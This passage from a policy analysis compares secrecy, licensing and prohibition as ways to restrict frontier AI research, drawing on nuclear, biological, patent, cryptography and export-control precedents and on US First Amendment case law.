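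| Project | Article VIII of the MIRI draft | The Act, as its sponsors summarize it |
|---|---|---|
| An optimizer that halves the computation needed for training | Restricted if officials call the saving dramatic | Outside the ban; the pause may affect its use |
| An interpretability method that also speeds up training | Restricted if the speed-up is large enough | Outside the ban; the pause may affect its use |
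| A medical imaging model | Exempt unless the work also advances general AI | Outside the ban |

An *optimizer* is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The same optimizer usually works on many kinds of model, so a team could develop one on medical images, claim the exemption for applications, and publish a method that language-model companies could use immediately. To prevent this, the body would have to judge the method separately from the project that produced it. The Act would not cover the paper, since a paper is not an AI system.

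Interpretability research examines what happens inside a model, usually to make it safer. Suppose a team finds a way to identify which training examples teach a model nothing. This helps explain the model's behavior, but it also lets developers leave those examples out and train faster. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, so the work would be restricted because it speeds up training. Classifying it as controlled rather than prohibited would let the team continue, and the body might allow the team to publish its findings about behavior without the method for selecting data. This won't always be possible, because the findings may themselves be the method.

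The medical imaging model would usually be an easy case, because it may outperform every radiologist at one task but does not exceed humans in most domains. But methods developed for medicine can also spread to other fields. In 2015, researchers in Freiburg published the U-Net, a network design for outlining cells and other structures in biomedical images. Several years later, it became a central part of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A body reviewing the U-Net in 2015 would have had little reason to restrict it, so such a body would need a way to reconsider methods that turn out to have wider uses.

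### How the US replaced its biology definition

Changing a definition can take a long time even when a government is determined to do it. In May 2024 the White House announced a policy with two categories, which The Dispatch's *New U.S. Rules for Dangerous Pathogen Research, Explained* called a win for science policy. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern, still limited to listed agents, though the list was longer than in 2012. Category 2 covered work that researchers could reasonably expect to create or enhance a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, whether or not it was listed.

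The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. The order's own definition of this research listed the seven outcomes that are now in the 2026 policy.

The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing". The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It kept the suspension in force until agencies issued guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) put the start date in mid-November 2026.

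The suspension had no end date. Scientists on the paused projects had to wait until officials wrote a better definition, and the officials lost nothing by being late. An AI body could avoid this by giving every temporary restriction an expiry date and keeping the old definition in force until the new one is ready.

### How the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee changed its rules

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had more success. NIH set it up in 1974, soon after biologists learned to move genes between species. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. In 1975 the committee drafted guidelines that were looser than the precautions scientists had agreed on at the Asilomar conference earlier that year. Dozens of biologists objected, and the committee tightened the guidelines.

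NIH's 1976 guidelines banned six classes of experiment, including cloning genes for potent toxins and releasing altered organisms into the environment. Other experiments could go ahead under one of four levels of physical containment, depending on the estimated risk.

Many of these estimates were educated guesses, so NIH tested some of them. Its scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus, polyoma, into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria inside a high-containment laboratory. The mice almost never became infected. Specialists also reviewed the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used and concluded that it was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH relaxed the guidelines in several steps, starting at the end of 1978. By 1982 it had replaced the bans with a requirement for advance approval. The committee advised on these changes, and the NIH director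 made the decisions.

NIH could learn from the polyoma experiment only because its rules allowed researchers to run it under strict containment. If an AI body prohibits all work on a method, it can't find out whether the prohibition was a mistake. Instead, it could let a few approved teams test restricted methods on a secure computer cluster and report the results only to the body.

AI tests would be less conclusive, however. The tests on mice showed fairly directly whether the bacteria could cause an infection. A test of a training method can show how much computation it saves, but not how much closer it brings anyone to superintelligence. A small saving on a small model is also weak evidence that the method is safe to release, because the saving may be greater on larger models.

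### Emergency changes in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General of the international technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could block approval.

The thirty-day limit is short enough to stop a hasty decision from becoming permanent by neglect, but the draft doesn't forbid reissuing the same change on day 31. The draft also leaves the ordinary procedure unclear. Article VIII lets the technical body modify the definitions under the process in Article III, but Article III's provision for ordinary changes lists six other articles and omits Article VIII.

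An emergency change comes too late to contain a method that is already public. If someone posts a much better optimizer online, a new category can stop further work on it in the countries that obey, but thousands of people may have already downloaded the paper. The emergency power is most useful when the body hears about a result before publication, for instance through the secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries that Article IX of the draft requires each country to have. Publicly announcing a restriction on a particular method can also do harm, because it reveals that the method probably works. The body may therefore have to describe the category in general terms and give the details only to those affected.

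### Who should change a category

Experience in biology supports giving different people power over different changes to the definition. The limits below are suggestions. The 30-day limit comes from the MIRI draft, and the 90-day limit matches the 2026 biology policy's target for reviewing a single proposal.

| Change | Who decides | How fast | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary widening | Head of the technical staff | At once, for 30 days | A specific method, a measured or credible effect, and a reason not to wait |
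| Lasting widening | The full deciding body | Before the 30 days end, or within 90 days if there is no emergency | Independent tests at more than one scale, and an estimate of the legitimate work it would stop |
| Narrowing | The full deciding body, on its own initiative or a researcher's petition | Within 90 days | Tests that show little gain, proof that the method is already widespread, or adequate defenses |
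| New outer limits | The legislature, or the parties to a treaty | No fixed time | Several years of decisions and their effects |

The head of the technical staff should be able to widen a category temporarily without waiting for a committee, which may take weeks to meet. But they should not be able to renew the change without new evidence, because a temporary restriction could then last as long as the biology suspension did.

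Narrowing the definition deserves more care, because nobody can withdraw a published method. But without a deadline, officials will tend to put it off, since they will get much more blame for a dangerous release than for a useful project that never happened. A researcher who petitions should therefore get a reasoned answer within the 90 days, even if the answer is no. The body could also move a method from prohibited to controlled first and watch what happens, much as NIH replaced its bans with advance approval.

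The legislature should define the outer limits of restricted research by its results, since definitions of this kind have lasted in biology, and let the body keep lists of examples within those limits. Researchers could then look up common cases, and a new method would not be exempt merely because nobody had listed it. The body could add a training technique to its examples without new legislation, but it could not extend its authority to ordinary medical software.

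Regular reviews also have to be more frequent than in biology, where the 2026 policy requires one at least every four years. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls 3-fold a year, it falls 81-fold in four years. At 10-fold a year, it falls 10,000-fold. A yearly review would be a sensible minimum, with an earlier one whenever the body finds in its own tests that a permitted method saves much more computation than officials had assumed.

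## Choosing between secrecy, licensing and prohibition

Once the body restricts a method, it has to decide what happens to the people working on it. *Secrecy* limits who may learn the results but lets people with clearance continue. *Licensing* lets researchers continue under conditions, such as keeping the work on a secure computer cluster. *Prohibition* requires them to stop working on the method.

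Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computation. If the government only makes the method secret, the laboratory can keep improving it and use it to train its next model, while competitors have to find it for themselves. A license might let the same team test the method on small models as long as it reports the results. Under a prohibition, the team and every other laboratory the law covers have to stop using the method.

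A government that wants to deny knowledge to rivals needs secrecy. If it is worried about accidents, it needs licensing, because a license can require precautions. If it wants to halt progress, it has to prohibit the research.

### Why secrecy does not slow the people inside

Governments usually make research secret because they want to use it. In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States could restrict AI research, cites an account of one such result, a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. American physicists started the first reactor, which used graphite, in December 1942, and the United States tested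 a bomb in July 1945.

According to that account, the German program only "might have been significantly different" with the American result, so it is plausible but not firm evidence that secrecy held a rival back. Secrecy clearly didn't hold back the American program, since the arsenal grew from about ten nuclear weapons in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967 under the strictest secrecy law the United States had ever applied to science.

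The formula from the discussion of chip limits shows the same thing for AI. Suppose better methods divide the computation needed by 3 each year inside a secret program, but only by 1.5 outside it. After 4.2 years, insiders need a hundredth of the original computation, while outsiders still need nearly a fifth and take more than 11 years to reach a hundredth. Secrecy would make chip limits last longer against outsiders, but it would not slow the insiders.

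Secrecy alone would not slow a private laboratory's own research. AI companies already keep their best methods from competitors, and a secrecy law would add criminal penalties for an employee who took a method to another firm, which could even help the leading company. Mark and Scher count national competitiveness among the benefits of classifying AI research, which makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead. They pair classification with government approval for training and release, and a government that wanted to slow domestic laboratories would have to rely on the approval requirement.

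Secrecy slows research somewhat, because fewer people can work on a problem and colleagues in different compartments can't compare notes. But rivals who can't see each other's progress may assume they are behind and work faster.

### How nuclear information becomes Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created Restricted Data, a category of information that is secret because of what it is about. Lawyers call such information "born secret", though the phrase isn't in the Act. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the earlier law and kept the category. It works as follows:

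1. Someone produces data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on making plutonium or enriched uranium, or on using these materials to generate energy.
2. The data are Restricted Data at once, unless the government has already released data of that kind. Nobody has to stamp the page first.
3. Government and contractor staff recognize such data with the help of classification guides, which list topics and say how secret each one is. They mark the document and lock it up.
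4. Only people who have a security clearance and need the data for their work may see them.
5. Anyone who passes the data on, intending to harm the United States or with reason to believe that it will be harmed, commits a crime. The government can also ask a court to stop publication, as it did in 1979 against the magazine *The Progressive*.

Steps 2 and 3 are harder for private researchers. The Department of Energy, which now runs the system, reads the Act as covering work done without government money or a government contract. But a private researcher doesn't have the guides, many of which are secret, and may not realize that a calculation is Restricted Data until an official says so.

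The US government has imposed secrecy on companies' research without stopping it. Around 1970 KMS Industries, a Michigan firm, was paying for its own research on fusion, using lasers to compress a pellet of fuel. The physics resembled that of a hydrogen bomb, so the Atomic Energy Commission let KMS continue only under a contract with secrecy terms. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium, and announced this in the Federal Register. Both companies continued their work, and in 1974 KMS produced the first laser fusion in a fuel pellet.

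The government releases information by removing it from the category. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could do so if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The 1954 Act set a looser test, that publication would not create "undue risk", and requires officials to keep reviewing what is secret. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Departments of Energy and Defense must both agree, and the president settles any dispute. The two departments can also move such data to a category misleadingly called "Formerly Restricted Data", which is still secret but can be handled under the military's ordinary rules.

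The 1954 Act also let private companies see Restricted Data so that they could build power reactors. It combined secrecy with licensing, since a company needed one permission to see the data and another to build a reactor.

### What nuclear secrecy achieved

Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for AI. They point out that only nine states are confirmed to have nuclear weapons and that no widely publicized report describes a terrorist group having one, though they say that secrecy's contribution "may be indirect". Its effect is hard to separate from that of the difficulty of making plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes large, visible plants.

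The evidence on secrecy is mixed. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed American plans that spies had copied during the war. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secret weapons data to design a bomb from public sources. The laboratory judged their design workable. By then, at least, knowing how to design a simple bomb was no longer the main obstacle to building one.

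More advanced bomb designs are probably better protected, because nobody can confirm that they work without a test. The harm done by secrecy is clearer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear research, although British scientists had helped build the first bomb, and Britain then spent years repeating work the United States had already done.

### Secrecy orders on patents

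The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any kind of invention once someone applies for a patent. Patent office staff screen the application and show anything sensitive to the defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and may not publish the invention, describe it to anyone new or file abroad. Anyone who deliberately breaks the order can be imprisoned for up to two years. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors may claim compensation, though it is difficult to prove what an invention would have earned if it had not been kept secret.

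At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office data in the Federation of American Scientists' table *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy asked for 168 of the new orders and the Air Force for 113.

None of the 356 fell on a private inventor, meaning someone who had developed the idea without government support. The share varies a lot from year to year:

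| Fiscal year | New orders | On private inventors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 48% |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 1% |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 20% |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 0% |
| All five years | 674 | 76 | 11% |

The table doesn't give the private share of all 6,471 orders in force. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 orders a year out of 600,000 applications, which is close to the patent office's count for 2020 but far below its count for 2024. Even at the 2024 count, fewer than one application in a thousand ends in an order. A former commissioner quoted in the article says a few dozen people at the patent office do this work.

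Most secrecy orders cover government-funded work, which FAS describes as "the government silencing itself". Outsiders can't easily judge whether the orders on private inventors are justified. *Invention Secrecy Hits Recent High* (Aftergood 2018) reported that the government had not released the criteria officials use.

The best measurement of the benefits and harms of secrecy comes from the Second World War, when a similar program put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept technology out of public view, but also made inventors move to other fields and held back later inventions that would have built on the secret ones. He could measure these effects because the government lifted nearly all the orders at once when the war ended, which has not happened since 1951.

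Britain has a comparable power under its Patents Act of 1977. Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish* explains that software checks every application for keywords and performance figures supplied by the Ministry of Defence. An inventor can't escape a secrecy order by withdrawing the application. The British test covers danger to "the safety of the public" as well as to national security, so it would apply to an AI method that might cause accidents.

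Both systems depend on the inventor applying for a patent. An AI researcher can instead post a method online or keep it as a trade secret, and the patent office won't see it in time either way. Even a patent application may come too late. In January 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order against three Israeli computer scientists, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, who had applied for a patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. They had already lectured on it, and the government withdrew the order within days of learning this.

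### The review of cryptography papers

Cryptography, the study of codes, is the closest precedent for restricting AI papers because it is also mostly mathematics and software. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had little competition from universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first exchanging a secret key.

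In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to warn a professional engineering society that some of its members' papers might break arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, one by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other by a group around the Seattle inventor Carl Nicolai. It withdrew both orders within months, after the inventors went to the press.

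The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education convened a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and lawyers, which recommended a voluntary scheme in 1981. Authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask an author to change a paper or hold it back, and a panel could advise if the author and the agency disagreed. The author was free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

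The NSA objected to few of the papers it received, and academic cryptography grew quickly through the 1980s. It is hard to name an important result that the scheme kept from a foreign government. When the agency objected, compliance depended on the author's employer. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

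Full secrecy didn't do much better at preventing discovery. At GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, James Ellis had the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks worked out a practical method in 1973. Three researchers at MIT found the same method independently in 1977, while GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997. Britain made little use of the lead of about four years that classification gave it.

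The voluntary scheme cost little and avoided a court fight. An AI body could use a similar scheme to learn about results early, provided it didn't rely on researchers to withhold work they badly wanted to publish.

### Export licenses, deemed exports and NSDD-189

Export licensing controls what goes to foreigners but does not restrict domestic work. For much of the Cold War and until 1996, US rules treated most encryption software as a munition. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually had to weaken what they sold abroad, often to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one using a network of ordinary workstations.

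Anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad over the internet in 1991. His supporters later exported the source code as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers overseas scanned it. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, under pressure from companies and from lawsuits such as *Bernstein*. But the weak keys remained in use, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many websites fall back to export-grade encryption and then break it. The controls may have helped the NSA read foreign messages, but there is much less public evidence of that benefit than of the harm.

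The deemed-export rule extends licensing to technology shared with foreigners inside the United States. Whether a license is needed depends on the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, and permanent US residents are exempt. A laboratory may therefore need a license before a Chinese employee can work on the same project as an American colleague. The rule affects AI laboratories more than most employers because many of their researchers are foreign citizens.

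Universities won an exception in the 1980s. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to papers due to be presented at an optics conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew about a hundred of them. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported a few weeks later that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but that open scientific communication accounted for little of it. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made it policy that the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the research. Otherwise agencies may not restrict it unless a statute provides for it.

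The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes proprietary research, whose results the owner withholds. The export rules have a similar exception and also exempt information that is already public.

Commerce could try to control an unpublished AI training method that a company shares with a foreign engineer, but a professor who intends to publish the same method is exempt. The exemption therefore protects the version that will spread furthest, and it gives researchers a reason to publish if they want to avoid a license. To restrict university papers, a government body would have to classify them or get a statute that overrides the directive.

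### Export rules on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created the first US export control specifically on model weights. Its new entry in the export list, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. In May 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said it would not enforce the rule, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes. A new rule formally rescinded it and removed 4E091, effective 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

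The November rule focuses on computation. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the center provides remote computing above a set limit to companies with headquarters or a parent in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100 chips. If the center's operator won't disclose enough about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows the center exceeds the limit. An AI body could copy that presumption so that applicants gain nothing by withholding information.

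Now that 4E091 is gone, the export list has no entry specifically for model weights. But Commerce can still send a company an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls that the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The article also shows that a nationality rule can affect the developer's customers. Many companies build a model into their own software, so a foreign employee who never logs in to Fable 5 might still use it through an internal tool. Each of these companies might have had to check its staff's nationality too.

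A letter is quick, but other researchers can't tell from it what the rules are. Gold (2026) writes in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the episode underscored the lack of a consistent framework. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that a permanent license requirement for weights would also need free speech safeguards, because nobody knows yet whether courts will treat weights as speech.

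### Licensing or prohibiting the work itself

A research license concerns how the work is done, unlike an export license, which concerns who receives something. Mark and Scher suggest three American regulators as models for AI. The aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design and then its manufacture. The drug regulator follows a new medicine through laboratory tests, human trials and sale. The nuclear regulator gives separate permission to build a reactor and to run it.

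Most of these permissions cover a product rather than the research behind it. For example, nobody needs a license to study aerodynamics. Of these regulators, the drug regulator comes closest to licensing research, since a company needs its clearance before trying a new medicine on people. Britain's licensing of embryo research is a closer model. A license for AI research could cap the size of test models, require a secure cluster and oblige the team to stop if a result exceeded a set threshold.

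Such conditions make a laboratory accident less likely, but they don't stop the team from publishing its method afterwards. A body worried about the method itself would have to add a condition on publication, which is a form of secrecy and has the same weaknesses. Licensing can also be slow. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may not keep up with AI, and a license that takes a year to obtain works as a temporary ban.

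Prohibition is the only instrument meant to stop the research everywhere. A weaker version withdraws public money, as the 2026 US policy on dangerous biology does. That can stop a university laboratory, but companies pay for most frontier AI research and could continue.

A ban can fail without anyone outside noticing. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and then secretly expanded its weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. The program depended on secrecy, and a government that classifies its AI research similarly makes it harder for others to believe that it has stopped the research that is banned.

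### Why AI is harder to keep secret

Nuclear secrecy began when a few governments held most of the important knowledge, but the basic knowledge in AI is already public. The paper that introduced the transformer has been online since 2017, and thousands of people know how to train a language model. A secrecy law could cover only new methods, and it would have to cover them early, since even the GCHQ example suggests that secrecy gives a lead of only a few years. Independent discovery would probably come sooner in AI because many more people are looking.

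Most AI research is also private. The American government owned the laboratories that made the first atomic bombs, and it could write secrecy into its contracts. With AI, it would mostly be stopping other people from publishing. Under the patent system, private inventors have received an average of 15 secrecy orders a year over the last five years with published figures. NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. Holding back 1 percent of those papers would take more than 50 orders a year.

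Finally, AI results are easy to copy. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison is useful but limited, because someone who stole a bomb design in 1950 still needed plutonium to build it, while someone who reads about a better optimizer can try it the same day on a rented computer. This gives a government body more reason to want secrecy but also makes secrecy harder to enforce.

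Secrecy could still work for a narrow class of AI results that only one laboratory has found, that took a lot of computation to find, and that nobody has described in public. A large developer's training recipe may qualify. Ordinary academic research rarely does, so a body that wanted to slow it would have to use licenses or bans, even though they affect many more people.

| Aim | Instrument | Precedent | Typical failure |
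|---|---|---|---|
| Deny knowledge to rival states | Classification | Restricted Data | Spies take it or others rediscover it, while the home program continues |
| Stop one new invention from spreading | Secrecy order | Invention Secrecy Act | The order comes after the inventor has talked, or the inventor never seeks a patent |
| Get early warning of sensitive papers | Voluntary review | NSA scheme of 1981 | Authors refuse, or someone leaks the paper |
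| Keep technology from particular countries | Export license | Encryption controls and deemed exports | Foreigners get it elsewhere, and foreign staff at home bear the burden |
| Manage accidents | Research license | British embryo research | Approval is slow, and published results spread anyway |
| Halt progress | Prohibition | Biological Weapons Convention | A state or laboratory continues in secret |

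## Giving the body powers that courts will uphold

A laboratory ordered to keep a training method secret, or to stop testing it, can ask a court to cancel the order. In the United States, the challenge is more likely to succeed if the order forbids publication, because the First Amendment bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and judges apply it much more readily to a paper than to an experiment.

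MIRI has revised Mark and Scher's study of these legal questions and published it under Mark's name alone. In the abstract of the revised version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) writes that the First Amendment "may" give algorithms some protection, whereas the first version called this likely. MIRI describes the study as a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise, so the study's predictions deserve some caution.

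### Orders not to publish

A *prior restraint* is a government order that stops speech before publication. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order against a scandal newspaper but allowed for rare exceptions, such as stopping a paper from printing troopship sailing dates in wartime.

In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. Its short joint opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. Justice Potter Stewart set a more exact test, requiring proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only one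 other justice joined his opinion, although Mark and Scher treat the test as the Court's rule and later judges have used it.

The Pentagon Papers were already classified when newspapers got them, but the newspapers printed them anyway, and the government had to go to court to try to stop them. A body that classified private AI research would also have to go to court to try to stop someone from publishing it.

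Only one court has directly considered a prior restraint on information that is secret from the moment it is created, as nuclear weapons data are. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, was about to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court for western Wisconsin heard both sides and temporarily barred publication on 9 March, according to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction.

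Warren reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. He found that the government had satisfied both the Atomic Energy Act and Stewart's test.

The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public. He rejected that argument in a second opinion. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared in November, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, and his ruling doesn't bind other judges.

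The hydrogen bomb case is the best precedent for classifying AI research, but it is a weak one. The bomb's destructive power was well known, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They also found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. Better evidence of danger would strengthen the government's case, but officials would still have to show that the damage was direct. A paper on a more efficient optimizer, for example, does no harm until someone uses the optimizer to train a model and that model causes a catastrophe.

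Congress could instead make publication a crime and prosecute people afterwards. This avoids the rule against prior restraints, but the law would still single out speech by its content, and a public trial might reveal more of the secret. Mark and Scher give the risk of further disclosure as one reason prosecutions over leaked nuclear data are so rare.

Courts are more likely to uphold restrictions that researchers have agreed to. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing to the agency before publishing it. The body could require a similar promise from researchers who want a grant or time on a government computer cluster, but those who need neither could refuse.

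### Source code and model weights

AI researchers often publish code with a paper, and courts have treated code differently from prose. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government told him he needed an arms-export license to publish it. A district court ruled for him in 1996, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code can be protected as a way for programmers to exchange ideas. The panel did not extend this protection to object code, the version a machine runs. The appeals court later withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so Bernstein's victory left no binding precedent.

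In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption code for his course on computers and the law. A different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code does when someone runs it. Courts have used this reasoning to uphold several restrictions. In 2001, for example, another appeals court let stand an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

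Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write and discuss them. They think weights are probably unprotected, because nobody reads trillions of parameters to exchange ideas. This distinction would help a body that wants to control finished models, but it is less useful for controlling research. Even if a court let the body block a working program, as in the DVD case, a competent engineer could often recreate it from the paper.

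### The easier test for licensing releases

Mark and Scher call a licensing scheme an administrative prior restraint because it doesn't forbid release outright. They expect courts to accept it if it has the right safeguards.

The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore theater, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because an exhibitor who disagreed with the censors might have to wait months for a judge. After *Freedman*, a censor must quickly either approve the film or go to court and prove it is unlawful. The court must also rule promptly. Other cases require criteria clear enough to limit an official's discretion.

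How closely a court examines those criteria depends on what they restrict. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, distinguishes rules aimed at a viewpoint, rules aimed at a subject, and rules that are neutral about content. A rule against models that explain how to culture a pathogen is aimed at a subject, so it faces *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A rule about storing weights securely is neutral and faces *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest. A licensing scheme would probably contain both kinds of rule.

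Much of this would matter less if a model's output were nobody's speech. Salib (2024) argues that it is nobody's, disagreeing with scholars who attribute it to the model's programmers or even to the model. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that the public has a right to receive the output, whoever the speaker is. Developers might also claim that designing a model is expressive. In *AI and the First Amendment*, an interview hosted by the AI investor a16z, the lawyer Paul Mezzina compares this to a radio station that plays the top 40. A simple algorithm chooses the songs, but courts would probably still treat the format as the station's expression.

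Even under strict scrutiny, the government may be able to justify a restriction by pointing to harm that has not happened yet. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to use international law. The government did not have to prove that either of the two groups in the case was planning an attack on the United States. But the Court stressed that the ban covered only work coordinated with such groups and left people free to speak independently. The precedent therefore fits a company that gives a dangerous model to a terrorist group, but not a scientist who publishes a paper for everyone.

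### Two orders to the same team

Suppose a university team finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computation, and the body orders it not to publish.

The body would probably have to meet something close to Stewart's test. It would need evidence that the method works in large runs, that rivals would not soon find it on their own, that someone would use it, and that disaster would follow. A tenfold saving would fall far short of that standard. The body would have a better chance if the method let anyone with a few chips reproduce a model already known to enable mass killing.

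Suppose the body lets the team publish but orders it not to run the method on more than eight chips. Running a program is conduct, and governments often restrict scientists' conduct, for example in experiments with smallpox. Mark and Scher find no constitutional right to technological innovation. A court that saw the order as ordinary economic regulation would ask only whether it was rational. If the court thought the order also affected expression, it would probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards. The government would need an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas.

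This last requirement could defeat the order. A small test of an optimizer is harmless in itself, so the body would be stopping it because of what the team might learn and pass on. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the creation of information as speech. No court has settled whether creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wants test cases to establish that it is, according to thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

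The order is easiest to defend when the experiment itself could do damage, as when a system rewrites its own code while connected to the internet. But research restrictions are supposed to stop work on algorithms that needs too little compute for chip limits to catch, and most of those experiments are harmless in themselves.

The body would also need researchers to report what they are doing, and the First Amendment limits laws that compel speech. The AI company xAI has challenged AB 2013, a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. The judge refused to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to LawAI. The lawyers in a16z's interview expect purely factual disclosures to survive more easily than opinions on contested subjects. The body could therefore ask how many chips a team used and how much computation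 it saved, but should be wary of requiring the team's opinion on whether its work endangers humanity.

### A clear grant of power from Congress

A court can also cancel an order because Congress never authorized it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to move electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. It held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide a question of great economic or political importance, a rule known as the *major questions doctrine*. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the rule would apply to a scheme for approving AI models.

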